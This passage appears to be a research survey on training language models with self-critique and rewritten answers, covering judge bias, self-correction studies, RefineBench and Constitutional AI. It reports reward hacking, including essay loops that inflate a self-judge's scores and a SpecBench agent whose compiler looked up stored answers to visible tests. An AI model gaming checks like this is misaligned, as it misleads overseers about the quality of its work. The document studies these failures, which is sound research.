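The proof for SFT assumes that the model can represent the distribution of selected answers. A related result for RL also requires a clear margin between the best answer and the second best. The theorems neither assume nor prove that the most likely answer is correct, so the researchers tested that separately. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples always beat a single random sample. It beat greedy decoding only for some combinations of model and task, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. A weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and the most likely answers were sometimes just short ones that skipped the reasoning. SFT on the selected answers raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% for one small model on competition mathematics and by 2% on school arithmetic. Those figures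 are slightly inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, that methods that improve a model without feedback search for the most compressible set of behaviours across many prompts, meaning that each answer helps to predict the others. If a model recommends daily watering in one answer and warns about soggy roots in five, the inconsistent answer takes more information to describe, so coherence favours changing it. They prove that this search, with a pretrained model as the starting assumption, optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. This suggests that a rewriting pipeline should compare answers across prompts rather than handle each prompt separately.

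### The gap between judging and producing

Self-improvement needs a model that judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on the difference. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the answers from a generator *f*, and let $\hat u_g$ be the score that a judge *g* gives. Reweighting the answers by a function *w* of that score, for example by keeping only those above a threshold, produces a new distribution $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in true quality:

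$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Suppose 5% of basil drafts are good, and the judge passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 40 good and 95 bad. The share of good drafts rises from 5% to about 30%, so the gap is about 25 percentage points. The relative gap divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, which gives 26% here.

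Training on selected answers improves a model only if its answers vary in quality, the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, and the trained model reproduces the selected answers. The gap is the difference in quality between the selected answers and the model's original answers. If the trained model falls short of the selected answers' quality by at most ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε.

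Song, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap when base models judged their own answers. On mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, provided the model reasoned before scoring. With almost every judging method, the smallest models had no positive gap. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly.

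On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%, while smaller models in the same family gained nothing. Checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one, so every model should have had a large gap between the two, but a model still has to be able to do the checking.

These results suggest that self-critique should correct slips in reasoning more readily than it supplies missing facts. They don't show how well rewriting works, because the gap measures selection among existing answers, and a rewriter must also be able to correct an answer.

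A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), complicates the trend with size. It tested 37 models on nine benchmarks with a closely related measure, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different family, and more accurate models gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check themselves as they write, which would leave fewer errors to find in a separate critique. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for two older families.

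The gap also closes with use. In the experiments by Song, Zhang and colleagues it fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds of self-training, at about the same rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model this decline with two equations:

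$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta_v E$$

$U_s$ is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answers it selects, and *E* is a driving force that grows with the difference between them. If *E* is roughly linear in that difference and α is larger than $\beta_v$, both uncertainties approach a limit exponentially. In the simplest case, judging never improves and the gap closes completely, so ordinary answers end up at the level of the first selected ones. The equations fit measured training curves well but are not derived from how networks learn. They also treat lower uncertainty as higher quality, so a model that grows confident in a wrong answer counts as improving.

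In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a small language model to one round's training data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. When the difference reaches zero, the new data contain little that the old data did not. In a 15-round run in which a model wrote and answered its own mathematics questions, the difference reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. The measure detects whether data are new, not whether they are correct, so a round of new mistakes would also score well.

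### The ideal target for a rewrite

Suppose the judge were perfect. There would still be many possible datasets of good answers, some close to the way the model already writes and some far from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. For a candidate distribution *q* and the original policy π it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

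It is zero if the two are identical, and large if *q* favours answers that are rare under π. An ideal dataset would have a high expected score $s(y)$ and a small divergence, with a number β > 0 setting the price of divergence:

$$\max_q \; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, s(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, a constraint that a Lagrange multiplier λ handles. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

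$$s(y) - \beta\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for *q* gives $\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, e^{s(y')/\beta}}$$

The objective is concave, so this is its maximum. Suppose the model outputs "water it daily" 90% of the time (score 0) and "check the soil" 10% of the time (score 1). With β = 0.5, the first answer has a weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second answer's probability rises from 10% to 45%.

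| Price of divergence β | Probability of "check the soil" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the objective has a maximum of 0.25. It equals 0.10 if the model is unchanged and −0.15 if all the probability moves to the good answer, because the divergence penalty then exceeds the score.

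Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, use this target to compare training methods. If the score is pass or fail and β approaches zero, the target becomes the original policy restricted to passing answers:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{Z}$$

*Z* is the share of drafts that pass. The distribution excludes bad answers and preserves the relative frequencies of the good ones. Rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution and needs 1/*Z* drafts per example on average. SFT on a single outside answer puts all the probability on that answer, however unlikely it was under π.

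Rewriting replaces π with the distribution of answers produced by drafting and then revising. Repairing failed drafts raises the yield, as calculated earlier, but the accepted rewrites no longer follow the ideal target. Suppose 8% of drafts are good and short, 2% are good and long, and the rest fail. The rewriter repairs half of the failures, and 90% of its repairs are long. Then 1,000 prompts yield 125 short answers and 425 long ones. Short answers make up 23% of this dataset, compared with 80% of the ideal target. Every example is correct, so a perfect acceptance test would not have prevented this shift.

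Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not bound it. They ask the rewriter to keep what is valid in the draft, and they measure how probable the rewrites are under the original model. Their derivation also assumes that the rewriter succeeds at least sometimes, and the rewriter they use has an expert's answer to work from.

Song, Chen and colleagues describe a correction that weights each rewrite by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. In principle, training on rewrites with these weights has the same average gradient as ordinary RL on first answers. But the weight is a product over all tokens. If each token is 10% less likely without the critique, a 100-token rewrite gets a weight of about 0.00003, while an occasional rewrite gets an enormous weight. They found that training was more stable and the final results were better without the weights,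 so they accepted the bias. Plain SFT on accepted rewrites is a special case of their method that also omits the weights. It learns nothing from failed rewrites, and in their tests it did worse than versions that learn from them.

### Selection on an imperfect score

In practice $s(y)$ is a judge's score, which is the true quality plus an error. The factor $e^{s(y)/\beta}$ depends only on their sum, so at β = 0.25, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 7.4, just as a real improvement of 0.5 would. Stronger selection on this score therefore also selects more strongly for the judge's errors. Judge overfitting can arise this way even with a fixed judge and no model deception.

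A loop that retries until an answer passes selects hard. Take a bad answer that the rewriter cannot fix and that the judge wrongly passes 10% of the time. If the judge checks it afresh in each of five rounds, the chance that it gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts have answers like this and the other 800 have good ones that always pass. With one check, 20 bad answers pass. With five, 82 pass at least once. The yield rises from 82% to 88%, but all the added examples are bad, and bad answers grow from 2.4% to 9.3% of the dataset. Song, Zhang and colleagues observed a similar effect when a judge compared answers in a knockout tournament. The gain from each further round generally shrank, which they attribute to surviving answers that exploit the judge's errors.

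Random judging errors do less harm in RL than in a loop that stops at the first passing verdict, because in RL they cancel over many updates. When Li, Sun and Deng had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each, only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every rubric item every time, but RL with that judge still worked well.

Systematic errors are harmful in both settings. The same researchers trained another judge on correct solutions from one model family and incorrect ones from another, and the correct ones happened to be longer. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on balanced examples did not improve until the researchers rebalanced the data.

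The 41% figure assumes that the five verdicts are independent. If the judge instead always misses the same tenth of faults and always catches the rest, the figure stays at 10% however many times it checks. But that 10% applies to the rewritten answers only if their remaining faults are a random sample. They aren't when one model both rewrites and judges, because it repairs the faults it can detect and leaves the others. Suppose half of the remaining bad answers have a fault that the judge misses 90% of the time, and the other half have one that it misses 10% of the time. Then 50% pass the first check and 70% pass at least one of five.

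A final check by another judge helps much more if its errors differ from the first judge's. With independent errors and a 10% false-pass rate, it would cut the 70% to 7%. A judge with the same blind spots would cut it only to 47%.

Some evidence suggests that such blind spots are real. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted other families' wrong answers slightly less often. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats whenever it gets the same question. A helper model from a different series detected these errors better than one of equal size from the same series.

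A model that often accepts its own errors may just be a lenient judge that accepts other models' errors too. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has the same blind spot when writing and judging. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, separates leniency from self-bias. It uses only wrong answers and tests whether judges still accept their own errors more often after adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each writer's errors are.

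### What would count against these accounts

The data-processing inequality is a theorem, and no experiment can refute it. What experiments can test is whether these ideas describe real rewriting pipelines.

| Claim about rewriting | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Without an outside signal, a loop cannot supply missing facts | Self-rewriting steadily corrects facts that the model gets wrong in every setting |
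| Self-critique works where judging is easier than producing | It helps as much on trivia as on mathematics |
| Gains end when new rounds stop adding new content | Accuracy keeps rising long after the novelty measure reaches zero |
| Rewrites close to the original policy cause less drift | Equally correct answers from outside change the model's other behaviour no more than its own rewrites do |
| Repeated selection exploits the judge's errors | An independent judge's scores keep pace with the loop's own judge through many rounds |

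## Tests of the rewriting loop before any training

Before training a model on rewrites, researchers can compare them with the drafts to see how good the data are. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine this way on seven tasks. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each wrote, criticised and rewrote its own answers for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but the gain depended heavily on the task.

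| Task | Gain, GPT-3.5 | Gain, ChatGPT | Gain, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 27.2 | 19.8 | 49.2 |
| Reversing the opinion in a review | 21.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words in a sentence | 9.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 |
| Making code more readable | 13.9 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Inventing acronyms | 14.8 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Making code faster | 8.2 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

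The largest gain in the table is 49.2 points, in the conversation task, where GPT-4's rewrites won 74.6% of comparisons and its first answers won 25.4%. Rewrites of equal quality would have won half the comparisons, so the lead over an even split is only about 25 points. GPT-4 also judged some of its own outputs. In the preference tests it served alongside human readers and agreed with them 68% to 82% of the time, and it scored readability by counting well-named variables.

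Rewriting did not improve results in mathematics because the critiques found few errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the models corrected some of them, and scores rose by more than five points.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the critique helps the rewrite. They compared specific critiques with generic ones, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with no critique.

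| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the opinion in a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific critiques did best on all three tasks, though by less than three points on the code task. The zero for reviews may have occurred because, without a critique, the prompt no longer made clear what to change. Most of the benefit came early, with the first round of code optimisation adding 5.0 points and the next two together adding 1.8.

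### The dispute over self-correction

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without any outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute about it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and co-authors, 2023) found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and co-authors argued that earlier work had overstated the benefits through impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons. For instance, some reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), the survey identified reliable error detection as the recurring condition for success.

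Stav and colleagues then tested five newer models. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On a task that asked for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to verify, a second pass raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the five models gained between one and seven points, and only two of those gains were statistically significant. This matches the theoretical expectation that self-critique works where judging an answer is easier than producing one. However, on the logic task the models reviewed and revised their answers without a separate critique.

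A second pass can also make good answers worse. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped.

The result on the puzzles is a failure at answer time, but revision could still be useful for producing training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 35% of the puzzles right at first and another 12.75% right after revision. A developer who knew the correct answers could keep whichever version was right and collect examples for 47.75% of the puzzles, over a third more than from the drafts alone. Without a reliable acceptance test, the data would also include answers that revision had made wrong.

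Some apparent corrections only repair the format of an answer. A model may reach the right result in its draft but write it in a form that the scoring program can't read, then fix the format in the rewrite. *The Calibration Floor* attributes most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to such repairs. The researchers extracted the answers again from the existing reasoning and forced them into a valid format, which closed a median of 71% of the difference between the total gain and the gain in content, in the cases where it mattered most. Format repair is still useful for a cold start, since an unreadable answer earns no reward in RL, but it doesn't show that the model found a mistake in its reasoning.

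*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports better results for small models. Adding an explicit self-critique step helped in most settings, but the effect was small. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a gain of twelve problems, and from 0% to 6.67% on a harder competition, a gain of two. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved by about two points on two other tests.

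### Self-bias in repeated translation

Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, where nobody can check an answer mechanically. In such tasks, the model's own score often decides whether a rewrite is an improvement. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far that score departs from real quality. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the score that a model is expected to give its answer *i*, and $\theta_i$ is the answer's true quality, then

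$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\right)$$

A positive bias means that the model overrates its answers on average. An average can hide a lopsided pattern, so Xu and colleagues added a second statistic, distance skewness. Write $x_i$ for the error $\hat\theta_i - \theta_i$. Let *D* be the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ and *S* the sum of $|x_i + x_j|$, each over all ordered pairs of errors, including each error paired with itself. Then

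$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

The statistic is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero, and 1 if every error is the same overestimate. If a model overrates one answer by 10 points and underrates two others by 5 each, its bias is zero but its distance skewness is 0.25, because the two sums are 60 and 80.

In the main experiment, six models translated 100 sentences per language from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model listed the errors in its own translation, which lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The model then rewrote the translation, and the rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. This continued for ten rounds. The researchers estimated true quality with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference, and rescaled its scores to match human ratings.

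Bias grew in all six models. It also grew in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini on two further tasks, mathematics and writing a text that contains about 30 given words. The loop helped somewhat on the word task. GPT-3.5 used every word in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate rose much faster, and the actual improvement then levelled off.

A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, at the start and after ten rounds. Zero is a perfect score.

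| Model | Own score, start | Own score, round 10 | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and its distance skewness from 0.45 to 0.69, with no measurable gain in quality. Only one person rated the translations, so small differences between the human scores mean little. But by round ten, GPT-4 rated its translations as almost perfect, while the rater still found the equivalent of three major errors in each.

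One sentence in the test concerned, in the reference translation, "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4's versions changed as follows:

| Version | GPT-4's translation (main part) | Own score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First rewrite | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
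| Second rewrite | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

The model's output gave the animals' age as the number of animals, and it said the rats had developed diabetes when it should have said they recovered from it. No rewrite corrected either mistake, but GPT-4 gave the second rewrite full marks.

The acceptance rule explains part of this pattern. A loop that keeps only the rewrites the model scores higher can't lower that score, so errors in the score accumulate. Rejection sampling has the same weakness if the model picks its own best answer. When LLaMA2-7B chose among 32 translations, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

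The rewrites did become steadily more fluent and clear on a separate automatic measure, in all three models that Xu and colleagues checked. This makes them harder to check as training data, because a reviewer is less likely to spot a smooth mistranslation than a clumsy one.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for the bias. The first was to use a larger model. In the LLaMA-2 family, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models kept growing. The second was outside feedback from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with the reference and marks the location, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. With this feedback, all three models improved over five rounds, and GPT-4 replaced the rats in its translation with "4-month-old mice". The experiment shows that GPT-4 could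 use accurate criticism, but a developer who already had reference translations could train on them directly.

### Essays and shared histories

Essays, unlike translations, have no reference text to compare against. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model acted as author and judge, and in both roles it received a rubric covering Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth, Details and Style. The judge gave written advice and scores from 1 to 10. Three people then scored every version by the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

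With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores rose and stayed high, while human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on conventions, the grammar item, which has the clearest rules and so left the judge the least room for error.

One of the runs Pan and colleagues print shows how scores can rise. The essay describes how a student learned to lead a choral speaking team and ends with a joke about the team's success. After the joke, a rewrite added a moral about "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration", and the judge raised the Depth score from 7 to 9. The next version was almost identical, but the judge lowered the Details score from 9 to 7.

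Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and they diverged more when the shared history was longer. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the difference between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant, though a study of only 23 essays could have missed a modest difference. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human scores for its essays rose again in the later rounds.

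The researchers suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but another of their results casts doubt on this as a full explanation. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the conversation that produced it, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the only fault were the model's idea of a good essay, these scores should have diverged from the human ones too. Much of the divergence therefore seems to come from the judge seeing the earlier drafts and advice. Scoring each rewrite in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

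In the translation experiment, the judge's bias grew even though it saw only the current version. That loop selected rewrites by score, whereas the essay loop passed every rewrite on to the next round. Selection can therefore inflate a pipeline's scores even when the judge sees no earlier versions. Rising model scores, such as the preference-model scores across revisions in Constitutional AI, need an independent check whether or not the judge sees earlier versions.

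### Whether newer judges favour their own text

Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and neither fully separates self-bias from general leniency. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) separates the two by having eleven models that handle text and images grade one another's conversations. From each score, the researchers subtracted the average score received by the model that wrote the answers and the average score given by the judge, then added back the overall average. Suppose model A's answers average 0.50 across all judges, A gives an average of 0.60 as a judge, and the overall average is 0.50. Without self-bias, A would give itself 0.60. If it gives itself 0.70, its self-bias is 10 points.

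All eleven models showed a bias in their own favour by this measure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the group, had the largest bias, at 12.9 points. A small model is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether to accept its own rewrites.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that several leading models favour their own answers even though they are good at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Asking the judge to score separate dimensions of quality reduced the bias in the most biased models. This supports checking a rewrite criterion by criterion instead of asking whether it is better overall.

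### Telling the model which criteria failed

Newer models still gain little when they have to find their own faults. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from eleven fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item. Each model gave a first answer and could rewrite it up to four times. Without guidance, the share of passing answers changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. When told which items had failed, most of the large models improved greatly.

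| Model | First answer | No guidance | Given the whole checklist | Told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | Not reported | 30.1% |

All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress, because an answer that goes from satisfying five of ten checklist items to satisfying nine still fails. There were also exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gained 7.8 points on law problems without guidance. But the main difficulty was knowing what to fix. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist items, the models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

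For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the checklist alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over unguided rewriting, and the marks against the failed items account for the rest. This somewhat weakens the case for rewriting, because a developer could also put the checklist in the first prompt, as in context distillation. Lee and colleagues did not test that setup.

The same checklist guided the rewrites and scored them, so 98.4% measures compliance with the checklist. Domain experts considered 96% of sampled items appropriate, but the checklist could still be incomplete. In an RL experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found answers that scored higher on the rubric but lost when judges compared overall quality without it.

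Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a good rewrite. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a set number of words or a required word in a certain position. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining error for the model. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B on only 17.4%.

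Size did not reliably predict performance among the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when the program asked it to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. Skill at rewriting is partly separate from skill at drafting, so a developer should test a candidate rewriter on the actual criteria.

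Failed runs often repeated an earlier version word for word, and runs that had done so were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often models stopped repeating themselves but did not reliably raise the final success rate. Separate contexts may make a judge more honest, as in the essay experiment, without making the rewriter more capable.

### Critiques compared with more samples

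Another test compares a rewriting loop with sampling more answers. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on JETTS, a benchmark covering mathematics, code and instruction following. In the loop, a judge criticised an answer, the model that wrote it could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. The two simpler methods were taking the model's single most predictable answer and letting the judge choose among ten separate answers.

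They divided the score after rewriting by the score of the better of two simpler methods, so a value above 1 would mean that the critiques had helped. The average ratio was below 1 for all six judges, ranging from 0.941 to 0.996. Rewriting often beat one of the two simpler methods, but not both.

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the rewrites to find out why. Some critiques praised a wrong solution because it was easy to follow. Others faulted the style of a correct solution, and the resulting rewrite sometimes introduced an error. Many runs ended after few revisions, and for Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's final choice was most often the original draft.

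The judges in JETTS were specialised models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had no answer key. Both they and the writers are now old. In RefineBench, the checklists came from institutions' marking criteria or reference answers, so the feedback contained information that the writer lacked. This extra information probably explains more of the contrast between the two results than the models' age does, because even Llama 3.1 70B, which was also used in JETTS, improved greatly with a checklist.

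### Code that improves only on the visible score

In programming tasks, researchers can measure the visible score and the real goal separately over a long run. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 revised code for up to 100 steps. In one set of tasks, the models tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a whole model. In another set, the models saw results on a few test cases, and the researchers scored the code on a full hidden set.

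The visible score improved without a real gain in 73.8% of the GPU runs and 46.8% of the others. On the GPU tasks, the gap between the rates of visible and real success widened from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Zhao and colleagues use the term reward hacking broadly, applying it to every such case. A small program can really become faster and still leave the training time unchanged if it was never the bottleneck. The distinction matters less for a data pipeline, because a useless revision would have been accepted based on its score either way.

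A clearer example comes from the newer part of the study, where an AI agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search chose the later version because its visible score was higher. Across the 30 tasks in this part, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, but none closed the gap.

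The earlier study also tested self-critique as a remedy, having the model review its revision history at certain steps for signs that it was exploiting the test. When the model did this after every apparent improvement, the rate of false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-processor tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other tasks. Random reviews at 15% of the steps helped on the graphics-processor tasks, while reviews at 10% or 20% did not, which looks more like chance than a dependable effect. Hidden tests detected the problem much more reliably than the model's own reviews did.

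### From better rewrites to a better model

Apart from the RL experiment on rubrics, these experiments leave the models' weights unchanged, and most score one answer at a time. Scoring answers individually can miss a fault that only matters when many answers share it. If hundreds of rewritten essays end with the same moral about collaboration, each can still earn a good score, but a model trained on them may learn to end every essay that way.

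Two sets of rewrites with the same average human score could also produce quite different models. A model can learn to repeat a mistake that recurs across many examples, while unrelated mistakes may partly cancel out in training.

The tests also cannot show whether the improvement would last without the loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied most of the checklists in RefineBench once it could read them. After SFT on such rewrites, a model would have to work out what a complete answer to a new problem requires without a checklist. It might learn to do this from the examples, or only to imitate their length and tone.

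## Training experiments on safety and character

Several groups have tried to make models safer by training them on answers rewritten to remove harmful advice or to follow a constitution more closely.

### Constitutional AI's supervised stage

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. When asked to criticise that answer, the same model wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrote the answer to advise against hacking.

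The revised answers responded to red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers mixed in unrevised answers to ordinary requests.

| Part of the data | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 182,831 (42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model) | 4 revisions | 731,324 |
| Ordinary requests | 135,296 (all from people) | 2 unrevised answers | 270,592 |

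The unrevised answers made up about 27% of the training mixture, and training made a single pass through it. Many of the 16 principles were near-duplicates that described harm in general terms, and the number used had no clear effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores.

Those scores came from reward models trained on human preferences. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The score from a third reward model, trained on both kinds of preference, also rose with each revision, so by that measure the gain in harmlessness outweighed the loss in helpfulness. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content and that later ones helped only sometimes. They also warned that reward models become less reliable at high scores, which is a reason to discount the later gains.

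Bai and colleagues compared these revisions with ones written without a critique. The critiques raised the harmlessness scores of small models but made little difference for large ones. Many critiques from the largest model (52 billion parameters) were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. For large models, the request to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they give readers some insight into why an answer changed.

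To rank the finished models, crowdworkers talked with two at a time and chose the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. The model trained on revisions was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was also more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than a model trained by RL on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. Both of these human-feedback models were more helpful than the model trained on revisions.

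The comparison with the helpful-only model is the most informative for a cold start, because models of that kind wrote the drafts and revisions. The trained model's first answers were less harmful than the helpful-only model's, so SFT preserved at least part of the improvement from critique and revision. The trained model did worse than the other human-feedback model, but that result is harder to interpret because the other model had been through RL and this one had not. Constitutional AI's RL stage later made the model much more harmless.

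### A replication with a small model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, an open model less than a sixth the size of the largest that Bai and colleagues used. Zhang first used a public dataset to teach the raw model to follow instructions. The model then criticised and revised its own answers to provocative questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised conversations.

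A further stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in each of 5,000 pairs. Zhang then compared the final model with the initial instruction-tuned model.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned model | After revisions and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
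| Conversation score, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation score, follow-up answer | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Conversation score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer, but its follow-up answers got noticeably worse. It also began ending some answers by wishing the user a great day and offering further help, then repeating both several times.

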